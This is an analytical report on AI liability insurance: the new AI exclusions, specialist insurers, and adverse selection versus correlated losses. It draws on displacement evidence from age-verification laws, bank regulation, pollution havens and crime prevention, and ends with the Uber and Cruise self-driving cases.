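By the end of 2026, American insurers were allowed to exclude AI from many ordinary business policies, and a few specialists sold separate AI cover. Economists don't yet have the kind of claims records for AI firms that they used to study health and car insurance. Evidence on who buys AI cover comes mostly from regulatory filings, the terms insurers offer, and a survey.

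### Permission to exclude AI

Most business policies say nothing about AI, so an insurer may have to pay for AI losses that it never priced. The industry calls this "silent AI" cover. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, published exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives a description of the three main forms from Verisk, ISO's parent company:

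| Form | What it removes if the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, in the part of a policy that covers products and completed work |

The forms are optional, but their wording is broad. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the forms define generative AI as any model trained on data that can create content or responses, including text, images and code. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that job. According to the Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, the definitions also don't distinguish between a company's own AI tools and services it buys from others. The insurer W.R.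 Berkley went further and drafted an exclusion for "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose cover because of an accusation alone.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for AI exclusions. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers, according to an April 2026 story in The Information. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

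Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 filing records for generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from none in mid-2025. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 2,369 of them were in force. Filings are made state by state, so an insurer that files in 49 states creates at least 49 records. A filing in force lets an insurer use the exclusion in that state, but doesn't show that any customer's policy contains it. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), wrongly presents filings as policies.

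Some insurers may never use their permission to exclude AI. AIG obtained it but says it has no current plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In September most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Most customers hadn't checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

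Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of AI cover, and some cyber insurers have confirmed they will pay for deepfake fraud. The broadest AI exclusions, known as "absolute" exclusions, have appeared in policies that protect company directors or cover employment disputes.

### What specialist insurers check

Specialist policies offer limits of $2 million to $50 million, and premiums range from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. The main sellers take different approaches:

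| Seller | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level; on sale since 2018 |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million for poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations |
| Testudo | Covers lawsuits against medium-sized and large companies that use generative AI; launched in January 2026 |
| AIUC | Up to $50 million for companies whose AI agents pass an audit |
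| CFC | Added explicit AI cover to seven existing types of policy in June 2026 |

Munich Re's experts test a system before insuring it and base the price on its error rate. If the test is accurate, a firm gains little by hiding that its system is unreliable. The firm may still know things the test cannot reveal, such as a plan to use the system on a new kind of customer.

AIUC requires the companies it insures to be certified under its own safety standard, and outside evaluators repeat their tests every quarter. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs has bought a policy on these terms. Quarterly testing discourages moral hazard, because a firm that drops a safeguard after buying cover risks failing the next test.

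Inspection is harder when the customer didn't build the model. The insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policies in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models. A business that uses ChatGPT may not qualify, and CSIS points out that these businesses are among the most likely to need cover.

### Which firms say they want cover

The most direct evidence on who wants AI insurance is a February 2025 survey by the Geneva Association, an international association of insurance companies. It covered 600 businesses, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All of them used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the previous three years, and the respondents had a say in their firm's insurance decisions.

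*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports that more than 90% of these firms wanted cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more than they currently pay for insurance. Cybersecurity was the risk they most often wanted covered, chosen by more than half. Demand was strongest in the United States and China, and among technology companies. Over 70% of firms with more than 50 employees said they would pay the extra 10%, compared with under 40% of the smallest firms.

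Demand for insurance was higher among firms that used generative AI more often and among firms that had experienced severe AI failures. The results were similar when Jia and colleagues controlled for firm size, country and industry. They interpret the pattern as a sign of potential adverse selection. However, frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand.

Firms' stated demand for AI insurance is weak evidence of what they would buy. Nobody in the survey had to pay, and Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high. Even so, a firm that spends $20,000 a year on insurance and would pay 10% more for AI coverage is offering only $2,000. If it expects $5,000 a year in AI losses, no insurer could profitably cover them in full at that price.

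One of the survey's two measures of demand was whether a firm believed its existing insurance covered generative AI. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed this. That belief may be wrong, and a firm that holds it has less reason to buy new cover. The survey also left out firms with no insurance, which probably include many of the judgment-proof firms that are a concern under the third view.

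Even accurate answers would not prove adverse selection, which requires riskier firms to want more cover than other firms that look the same to the insurer. An insurer that knows how much each firm uses AI can charge heavy users more.

Insurers can ask about AI use and past failures. A severe failure may also have led to a lawsuit or an insurance claim that they can check. A firm that lost $1 million to a faulty agent may also have fixed the fault and become safer than its rivals, and it may want insurance because the loss made it less overconfident.

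Some of the survey's results fit advantageous selection better. Firms whose AI makes small mistakes every week probably have weak controls, but they were not clearly more interested in insurance. Jia and colleagues suggest that these firms may be able to afford small losses. Larger firms were more interested in insurance, and they may have more staff to check what their AI does, but the survey didn't measure how careful firms were.

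AIUC's customers should also be safer than average because they have to pass its audit. Careless firms might apply and fail, which is screening, or they might never apply, which is advantageous selection. AIUC's application records could show which it is.

### Who pays when a model fails

Leading AI developers have little insurance compared with the claims they face. OpenAI's cover, for example, is reportedly limited to $300 million. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that arranged that cover, says insurers lack the capacity to insure such companies fully. Developers also use their contracts to leave much of the risk with deployers.

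OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If the fifteen-person firm from the first section pays a provider with similar terms $50,000 a year, and a fault in the model makes its agent send $1 million to fraudsters, the firm could recover at most $50,000 from the provider. It would have to cover the other $950,000 itself. Several developers do, however, promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims. In a study of British law that CSIS cites, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that most businesses have to accept standard terms that shift liability away from large AI suppliers.

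Deployers' total losses are unclear. CSIS gives examples ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost because of its chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. These examples involve different risks, although CSIS attributes them to a single kind of failure, in which an AI system confidently produces false content. Anthropic's settlement concerned copyright, and in another example, the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake. Insurers can price such risks separately, so the wide range of losses makes each one look less predictable than it is.

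According to data from Testudo, which sells insurance against lawsuits involving generative AI, the cumulative number of such lawsuits in the United States grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. But a cumulative total can only rise, and this one doesn't show how many companies were using AI or how much they paid.

### Correlated losses

Because deployers bear most of the cost of a faulty model, their insurers could face many claims at once. Kalinich says insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. This could make AI hard to insure even if firms had no private information.

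Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms for $1 million each, and each has a 1-in-100 chance a year of losing the full amount. If the faults are separate, the insurer will almost never face more than 20 claims in a year, as in the earlier example about court rulings. But if every firm uses the same model and the only danger is a fault that hits them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Investors want a return of 5% a year on the money that backs the policies:

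| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per firm | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Money needed to back the policies | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of that money per firm | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Premium | $11,000 | $60,000 |

Firms willing to pay twice their expected loss would buy cover in the first case but not in the second. Inspecting each firm wouldn't help, because careful firms would suffer from the shared fault too. Spreading the firms evenly over ten unrelated models would help. The insurer could then hold $200 million, enough to pay if two models failed in the same year, and charge $20,000. But only a handful of companies supply the leading models.

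### Is the pool unravelling?

General liability insurers never charged separately for AI, so no AI premium could have driven safe firms away before the exclusions. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, said in February 2026 that these insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". Hidden information could still be a cause of the exclusions, because insurers may refuse a whole group without first trying to sell to it and losing money, as Hendren found among people with health problems.

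Cyber insurers have been the most willing to cover AI, even though they also struggle to see how careful their clients are. Hidden information alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the AI exclusions. Cyber insurers also have about two decades of claims to learn from, which suggests that insurers' unfamiliarity with the losses matters more.

The specialist insurers' limits also suggest that private information is not the main obstacle to coverage. AIUC audits its clients and retests them every quarter, but it insures each one for no more than $50 million. If private information were the main obstacle, firms that pass these checks should be able to buy much more. The limits could also reflect how new these insurers are, or doubts about their own tests.

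Insurers' stated reasons are mixed. Fenwick lists the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses, and the possibility of widespread harm. A firm that uses an opaque system may understand it no better than the insurer does. A survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market found that insurers know little about how clients use AI, partly because they collect little data about it when they sell policies. Insurers could fill some of that gap by asking better questions.

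CSIS considers hidden information the most fundamental problem. It relies on the Geneva Association's assessment of generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use to judge whether they can cover a risk. But CSIS gives two different lists of the three criteria that AI fails. Both include hidden information and the largest possible loss. The third criterion is the frequency of losses in one list and the average size of a loss in the other.

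The second list fits the original better, because Jia and colleagues expect AI losses to become frequent enough to measure in the medium term. They also call their ratings subjective and don't rank hidden information above the other problems. Two of the three failed criteria on the second list concern the size of losses. Fathom, which paid for CSIS's report, promotes independent audits of AI systems, a remedy aimed mainly at hidden information.

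CSIS also illustrates the insurers' retreat with a Geneva Association table of 14 AI risks and eight kinds of policy, in which 90 of the 112 combinations count as excluded. But the table is adapted from work Aon published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed. Some of the gaps also have little to do with AI. For example, employment insurance doesn't normally cover patent infringement.

On this evidence, insurers seem to be excluding AI risks more because losses are correlated and unfamiliar than because the pool is unravelling. These problems need different remedies. Audits can reveal hidden risks, and shared records of AI incidents would help insurers price unfamiliar ones. Correlated losses require more capital, possibly with government support, or less dependence on a few models.

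The problem may also be temporary. Legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

Until then, the exclusions could themselves cause adverse selection. Suppose two insurers each have 100 clients, including 10 heavy AI users with expected AI losses of $8,000 a year each. The other 90 have expected AI losses of $200 each, so AI costs each insurer an average of $980 per client. One insurer then excludes AI, and six of its heavy users move to the other, whose policies still don't mention AI. The second insurer's average AI cost per client rises to about $1,380, which gives it a reason to exclude AI too.

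This would make insurers with silent policies the lax venues. Heavy users would move to them only if they read their policies and believed that a silent one would pay. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, so relying on silence is risky. If most customers haven't checked their cover, as Lucas reports, few will have switched insurers for this reason.

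### The claims data that would settle it

The most useful records would show what an insurer knew about each firm when it set the price, how much cover the firm bought, and what it later claimed. Researchers could then apply Chiappori and Salanié's test to AI firms, but only with a large sample. If 6% of well-insured firms and 4% of otherwise similar firms with less cover made a claim each year, researchers would need about 1,000 firms in each group to distinguish that gap from chance.

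A link between cover and claims could still come from moral hazard rather than adverse selection. Researchers could use the exclusions to separate the two, because states approved them at different times and some refused. They could follow one insurer's clients in states that allowed its exclusion and states that did not. If the clients that left for policies silent on AI, or bought specialist cover, already had more AI losses than those that stayed, that would be evidence of adverse selection. Cutler and Reber did much the same with Harvard employees, using their medical spending from before they switched plans.

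Specialists could also record what later happens to firms that fail or refuse their audits, because hidden information may matter most among firms insurers turn away, as it did in Hendren's study.

To measure correlated losses, insurers would need to record which model was involved in each claim and when the fault occurred. They might then see claims from unrelated firms that used the same model cluster in the same week. A few years without such a cluster would not rule out the risk of a shared failure, because a failure with a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of not happening in a decade.

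## How much activity moves when one authority tightens: evidence from other fields

Whether tighter terms reduce total harm depends on how many excluded deployers carry on elsewhere and how much harm they do there. Researchers have studied both questions in other fields, after governments tightened rules for adult websites, banks and polluting factories, and after police and property owners made particular places harder to steal from.

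### The break-even rule

Suppose each deployer that a strict venue excludes used to do one unit of harm a year. A share *d* of them, the displacement rate, moves to a lax venue, where each does *m* units. The rest reform or stop, and do *r* units each on average. Harm per excluded deployer was 1 and becomes *dm* + (1 − *d*)*r*. If moving makes deployers more harmful, total harm falls only if

*d* < (1 − *r*)/(*m* − *r*)

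With *r* at 0.2, the limits are:

| Harm after moving (*m*) | Total harm falls if the displacement rate is below |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 17% |

If moving doesn't make deployers more harmful, total harm falls whenever anyone reforms or stops. The limit also depends on how much the new terms reduce harm among deployers that don't move. If those deployers still do 0.6 units of harm each instead of 0.2, the limit for *m* = 1.5 drops from 62% to 44%.

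Deployers rarely cause equal amounts of harm. The rule still works if *d* is the share of the group's original harm caused by the deployers that move, and *m* and *r* are multiples of the harm each deployer caused before. For example, 2 of 10 excluded firms might move, having caused 60% of the group's harm. If their harm then doubles while the other eight cut theirs to a fifth, total harm rises by 28%, even though most of the firms reformed or stopped. Setting *d* to 20%, the share of firms that moved, would wrongly show total harm falling.

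The rule leaves out deployers that stay at the strict venue and become safer, so it understates the benefit of tightening.

### Adult websites

Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required adult websites to check that visitors are at least 18, for example by asking for a government ID. Pornhub, the largest site, blocked visitors from nearly all of those states rather than check ages. Its two biggest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws. People in the blocked states could switch to a rival or use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a device appear to be somewhere else.

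Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured how many did each. They used browsing records from about 550,000 devices whose owners had agreed to let a market research company track them. The company knew where the owners lived, so a VPN did not hide their state. Brown and colleagues compared devices in states that Pornhub had blocked with devices in states that it had not blocked, or had not blocked yet, from 16 weeks before each block to 8 weeks after it. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the 25 most popular adult sites, the results were roughly:

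| | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that never complied | 50 | 60 |
| Sites that complied | 50 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |
| Non-compliant sites' share | 50% | 67% |

VPNs accounted for almost all of the 30 hours that remained at compliant sites. Another 10 hours moved to non-compliant sites, and 10 stopped.

The displacement rate depends on whether the venues are websites or states. If they are websites, 10 of the 50 restricted hours moved to a laxer one, a rate of 20%. If they are states, the hours watched through VPNs also moved, because VPN users escaped their own state's law by appearing to be in another. The rate is then 40 out of 50, or 80%. Viewing that stopped did no further harm, so *r* is zero. At a rate of 80%, the laws therefore reduced harm unless the displaced hours became more than 1.25 times as harmful as before.

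Only 10 in every 100 hours of viewing moved to the non-compliant sites, even though their share of viewing rose by 17 percentage points. If those 10 hours had stopped instead, the share would still have risen to 63%, because viewing at the compliant sites had shrunk. A regulator who saw only the shares before and after could easily mistake a decline at strict venues for a move to lax ones.

Half the viewing was never under effective oversight, much as the third view predicts for the riskiest AI deployers. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pornhub complied because it was the best-known site and had already faced scrutiny for hosting child pornography. The laws therefore restricted the most visible site but not less visible ones.

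Almost all the viewing that changed sites went to XVideos and XNXX, and Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift to sites outside the top 25. Displaced activity does not necessarily move to obscure places where no authority could find it.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, used Google search data. It found that three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub, the largest compliant site, had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest non-compliant site had risen by 48.1% and searches for VPNs by 23.6%. The 51% fall is close to the 54% fall in time spent on Pornhub that Brown and colleagues measured. The 48.1% rise is relative to the rival's own, smaller starting point, so it does not mean that half of Pornhub's audience moved there. Google assigns searches to places by internet address, so the data can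 miss people who are already using a VPN.

The browsing records have gaps too, since they leave out private browsing and cover only adults, whereas the laws are meant to protect children. Computers made up 87% of the devices, although most people visit these sites on phones. The indirect evidence about children is mixed. People aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, but viewing fell more on computers in homes with children than in homes without.

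Eight weeks may also be too short to show the full effect. Time on all adult sites fell by about 3% in the first month and 8% in the second, so some people may have taken a while to give up.

Both studies show how readily people changed sites or used a VPN, but not whether those people were the ones the laws most needed to reach, or whether they came to more harm afterwards. Bank lending data come closer to answering these questions, because lenders' records contain some information about risk.

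### Banks

Banks can lend in other countries when rules at home restrict them. In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, Houston, Lin and Ma (2012) studied the loans and other investments that banks from 26 countries held in 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and compared their growth with surveys of each country's banking rules. Other things being equal, holdings in the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities grew about 2.25 percentage points a year faster than in the country with the most. Average growth was only 2.9% a year. Over a decade, the difference would leave the laxer country with about a quarter more foreign bank money.

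The rules mattered much more when the receiving country was rich and protected property and creditors well. Banks apparently wanted light rules for themselves but strong legal rights against their borrowers. Houston and colleagues conclude that lax regulation alone does not attract much capital, which limits how far governments can compete by relaxing their rules. Similarly, an AI firm looking for a lax jurisdiction may still want reliable courts, electricity and payment services, which many such jurisdictions lack.

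Governments may also change their rules because money is arriving or leaving. Houston and colleagues tested for this in several ways and got similar results, though they acknowledge that the problem is hard to rule out. Their figures do not give a displacement rate, meaning the share of lending discouraged by one country that went to another, and do not show whether the money that moved was riskier.

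Ongena, Popov and Udell (2011) looked at risk directly in *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, a study of about 9,600 firms in 16 countries of central and eastern Europe, where subsidiaries of western European banks do much of the lending. Subsidiaries of an Austrian, a Belgian and a French bank dominated the Czech market, for example. Ongena and colleagues mapped which banks had branches in each of 1,976 towns and villages, so they could compare firms in the same country whose local banks answered to different home-country regulators.

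The study treated firms without audited accounts as riskier because banks know less about them. These firms were 6.9% less likely to be refused credit where the local banks came from countries with tight restrictions on banks' activities than where the banks came from countries with loose restrictions. For firms with audited accounts, the home country's restrictions made no clear difference. Banks seem to have sought risks abroad when they could take fewer at home.

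Not every strict rule had this effect. In the version published in 2013, Ongena and colleagues report that banks lent more cautiously abroad when their home countries made it harder for new banks to enter the market. Barriers to entry protect a bank's profits, so it has more to lose from a bad loan. Restrictions on a bank's activities, by contrast, reduce its profits and give it a reason to look for profit elsewhere. A strict AI venue might therefore displace less risk if its terms also give deployers something valuable, such as access to better customers.

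The study has no records of which bank made each loan, so it assumes that firms borrow locally. Lack of an audit is also only a rough sign of risk, since about half the firms in the sample had none. The results suggest that displaced lending went to riskier borrowers, but they don't show how many of those borrowers later failed to repay, which is needed to estimate *m*.

Activity can move without becoming riskier, as may have happened with leveraged lending in America. Leveraged loans go to companies that lenders consider risky, often because they already have heavy debts. In March 2013 three regulators told banks to be more careful with these loans. *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that large, closely supervised banks cut back, though only after the regulators had clarified their guidance. Much of the business moved to nonbanks,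 such as private equity firms, which the guidance did not cover. The paper did not find that the nonbanks lent on laxer terms than banks, so *m* may have been close to 1.

However, the nonbanks also borrowed more from banks. In *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), an article on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, the same researchers suggest that this money may have financed the nonbanks' new lending. If so, the banks still carried part of the risk they appeared to have given up.

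Suppose a bank stops making a $100 million loan to a risky company. A nonbank makes the loan instead, using $40 million of its own money and $60 million borrowed from the same bank, and it must repay the bank before recovering its own money. If the company fails to repay $30 million, the bank loses nothing, whereas before it would have lost all $30 million. If the company fails to repay $70 million, the nonbank loses its $40 million and the bank loses $30 million instead of $70 million. The guidance has made the bank safer, but by less than the loan's removal from its books suggests.

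A strict AI provider could be in a similar position if it refused a customer and then sold access to a reseller that served the same customer. The provider would record one fewer risky deployer, but the customer would still be using its model.

### Polluting industries

Economists have debated for decades whether strict environmental rules send dirty industries abroad, which is called the pollution haven effect. Early studies mostly found no such effect, and a few found that industries with high pollution-control costs exported more than others. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, argued that these results came from flaws in the method.

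Many of those studies compared industries at a single moment. An industry can have high pollution-control costs and still export a lot because it has some other advantage, such as access to raw materials. The usual measure of regulatory cost can also mislead. Suppose an industry has three factories of equal size, which spend 1%, 1% and 10% of the value they add on controlling pollution. The average is 4%. If cheaper foreign competition closes the dirtiest factory, imports rise and the average falls to 1%. A researcher would see imports rising as regulatory costs fell, the opposite of what a pollution haven effect would produce.

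Levinson and Taylor followed about 130 American manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and measured changes within each one. They used the location of polluting industries around the United States to isolate cost changes that did not result from trade. A 1% increase in an industry's pollution-control costs raised its net imports from Mexico by 0.4% and from Canada by 0.6%. Without the location-based correction, the estimates were only 0.2% and 0.4%.

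Regulatory costs had a modest effect overall. For the average industry, they accounted for a change in net imports equal to 10% of the growth in trade over the period. But in a 2004 version of the paper, Levinson and Taylor reported that the figure was more than half for the 20 industries that regulation hit hardest. So even when the average effect across an economy is small, a lot of activity can move where the rules are most costly, and strict AI rules are likely to cost the riskiest uses most.

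Levinson (2009), in *Technology, International Trade, and Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing*, found that most of the fall in US manufacturing pollution came from changes in technology, not from moving factories abroad. Some of the fall came from a shift towards making cleaner goods, but growing imports of polluting goods could explain at most about half of that part. In terms of the break-even rule, *r* fell a long way because factories that stayed open became cleaner.

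The World Bank's 2020 World Development Report stated that polluters had not moved to developing countries in response to tighter rules. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen) offers a counterexample. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Most of the affected American plants recycled car batteries and similar batteries, which releases a lot of lead.

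Lead in the air near the affected American plants fell by about 44%. Exports of used batteries to Mexico, which had been flat since 2005, quadrupled by the end of 2014. The value added by Mexican recycling plants grew by 62% between 2003 and 2008 and by 243% between 2008 and 2013. Over the same periods, growth in similar Mexican industries fell from 78% to slightly below zero.

Tanaka and colleagues then compared babies born to mothers living within two miles of the Mexican plants with those born to mothers two to four miles away. Before the American rule changed, 9.5% of babies near the plants had a low birthweight. The change raised that by about 2 percentage points. Among mothers who used Ministry of Health hospitals, who tend to be poorer, it raised the rate by nearly 5 points from 12.8%. The effect among mothers who used other hospitals was not statistically significant.

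This is unusually direct evidence of harm where the activity moved, but it does not show that total harm rose. The export figures give growth from an unstated base without showing what share of American recycling moved, and researchers had no systematic measurements of lead in the air around the Mexican plants. People near the American plants also benefited from cleaner air. If recycling a battery in Mexico did three times as much harm as it had in the United States before oversight tightened, and recycling that stayed in the United States did a fifth as much as before, total harm would have fallen only if less than 29% of the recycling had moved.

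A great deal of work crossed the border even though the cost of staying was not enormous. One estimate put the cost of meeting the new American limit at $9.6 million a year for 14 plants together, or about $700,000 each. Mexico was the only practical destination with weaker rules. The United States has not ratified the international treaty on trade in hazardous waste, so it can legally send used batteries only to Canada and Mexico, with which it has separate agreements. This restriction concentrated the harm in Mexico, but it would also have made the movement easier to notice, and easier to stop if the two governments had wanted to.

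### Crime that moves and benefits that spread

Criminologists have spent longer than researchers in other fields studying whether prevention merely moves a problem. Situational crime prevention makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding in a particular setting, for example through better locks or street lighting. Critics have often assumed that offenders then go somewhere else.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects, containing 574 checks for side effects. It found displacement in 26% of the checks. In 27% it found the opposite, a fall in crimes that the project had not targeted, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, when displacement occurs, it tends to be smaller than the reduction in crime that the project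 achieved.

The 26% figure measures how often researchers saw signs of displacement, not how much crime moved. A project that shifted one burglary in fifty would count the same as one that shifted half. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and advises readers to treat the figures as a general guide. Researchers also tend to look for displaced crime close to the project, so they could miss offenders who went further away or switched to online fraud.

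Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, give two reasons why the benefits of crime control might spread beyond the targeted area. Offenders may not know how far the extra risk extends, so they avoid neighbouring streets too. They may also overestimate how much the rewards of a crime have fallen.

If the benefits spread, so that each exclusion also reduces harm among other deployers by *b* units, total harm falls as long as *d* is below (1 − *r* + *b*)/(*m* − *r*). With *r* at 0.2 and *m* at 3, a *b* of 0.3 raises the break-even limit from 29% to 39%. This could happen with AI if one provider's ban made fraudsters nervous about using any provider. But the effect depends on fraudsters being unsure whether another provider will accept them, and they can find out by trying to open an account, which is much safer than testing whether the police are watching the next street.

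### What makes activity move

None of these studies estimates both *d* and *m* for the same activity. The adult website data give the best estimate of how much activity moves, and the battery data give the best evidence of harm afterwards. Comparing the fields suggests three conditions under which a large share of activity will move, but this pattern comes from only a few cases and has not been tested.

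The first is that moving takes little money or effort compared with complying. A viewer can switch on a VPN in minutes, and a shipowner can change a ship's registry without moving the ship. Moving a factory is expensive, which may explain why most American manufacturers cleaned up instead of leaving. Battery recycling was different because companies could keep their factories in place and send the batteries abroad. Much AI work can move in the same way, because a firm's staff and customers can stay in place while its requests go to a different model or a data centre in another country.

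Customers must also follow. Someone who watches videos is the customer, so nobody else needs persuading. A company that needs a risky loan will generally take it from any lender offering similar terms, and a battery maker can use lead from either side of the border. Suppose the fifteen-person firm from the first section would have to spend €60,000 a year on a human reviewer to satisfy its model provider, while moving to a laxer provider would cost €40,000 once, mostly for testing the agent again. If every customer stays, the move pays for itself in eight months. But if one customer in twenty leaves because a bank or a newspaper warns them about the new provider, the firm loses €100,000 of its €2 million annual turnover. Moving would then never pay unless the firm also saved more than €40,000 a year by no longer serving those customers.

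Households rarely ask which model an app uses, so this firm's customers might well stay. A hospital or a bank buying an AI system is more likely to ask, and a fraudster's victims don't choose which model the fraudster uses.

Finally, activity can move only if someone else has room for it. XVideos and XNXX were already running and could serve more viewers at little extra cost, which helps explain why viewing moved within weeks. Mexican battery recycling grew more slowly because companies had to expand plants and open new ones. Tanaka and colleagues could identify 8 recycling plants in the census data for 2003, 11 in 2008 and 15 in 2013. Nonbank lenders needed money to lend, and some of it apparently came from the banks whose lending they were replacing, so regulators could have slowed the migration by also restricting bank loans to nonbanks.

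An AI deployer that only runs a finished open-weight model can easily find spare capacity, so it could move as quickly as adult websites did. If a deployer needs thousands of advanced chips, moving could take years, as it did for batteries. In that case, a regulator who measured displacement a few months after tightening the rules would find very little and might wrongly conclude that the activity could not move.

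## What AI companies did when governments tightened rules

Governments have only recently begun to restrict AI directly, so few companies have had to respond. The longest record of how companies respond comes from self-driving cars. American states set very different rules for testing them, and a company can truck a test car from a strict state to a lax one in a day.

### Uber in Arizona

In December 2016 Uber started a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without the test permit that California required. It argued that its cars didn't count as autonomous because an employee sat in the driver's seat. A video soon showed one of the cars running a red light. After a week, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of the pilot's 16 cars and offered to process a permit application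 quickly.

The next morning Uber trucked the cars to Arizona with the governor's support. The state required no application, only that someone, in the car or elsewhere, be able to direct the car if necessary.

Uber had warned that it might take its cars to a friendlier jurisdiction, and the timing of its move to Arizona is hard to explain otherwise. But it may have had other reasons to go. *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State* (Kokalitcheva, 2016) noted that Uber already had a research partnership with the University of Arizona, and that a spokesman would not say whether the move was a reaction to events in San Francisco.

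On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely instead on the operator, who was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone.

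The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing cause. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. It could check on operators by video but rarely did. It also switched off Volvo's automatic braking whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In simulations of the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, Volvo's braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

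The NTSB also blamed Arizona's insufficient oversight. The governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the NTSB issued its report in November 2019, any other company could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had.

Of the AI cases, this one most closely fits the view that tighter rules push risk to places with weaker oversight. A company refused inspection, moved within a day to a state that didn't inspect, and turned out to have serious safety problems. The displacement rate for those 16 cars was close to 100%.

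It is much harder to say whether the move made Uber more dangerous. California's permit required trained operators who actively monitored the car, earlier testing in controlled conditions, and crash reports. Uber already trained its operators for three weeks and banned them from using phones. The conditions the NTSB lists for California don't include a second operator or a working backup brake, so Uber might have had the same crash in San Francisco with a permit. The NTSB noted that nobody had comprehensively studied whether any state's rules worked.

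Uber was also unusual in initially refusing California's terms for testing with an operator on board. Many companies accepted them, and the state had issued 62 such permits by January 2019. Uber itself obtained one in March 2017 for a couple of cars, while it built up a fleet of 40 around Tempe. No one knows whether the other permit holders were more careful, since the NTSB examined Uber's practices only because someone had died.

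In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, in part because it said the company had misrepresented the incident. Cruise was already operating in Arizona and Texas and could have shifted its work there, but within days it halted driverless service everywhere. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later. Cruise needed the trust of its passengers and parent company, and moving cars to another state would not have restored it.

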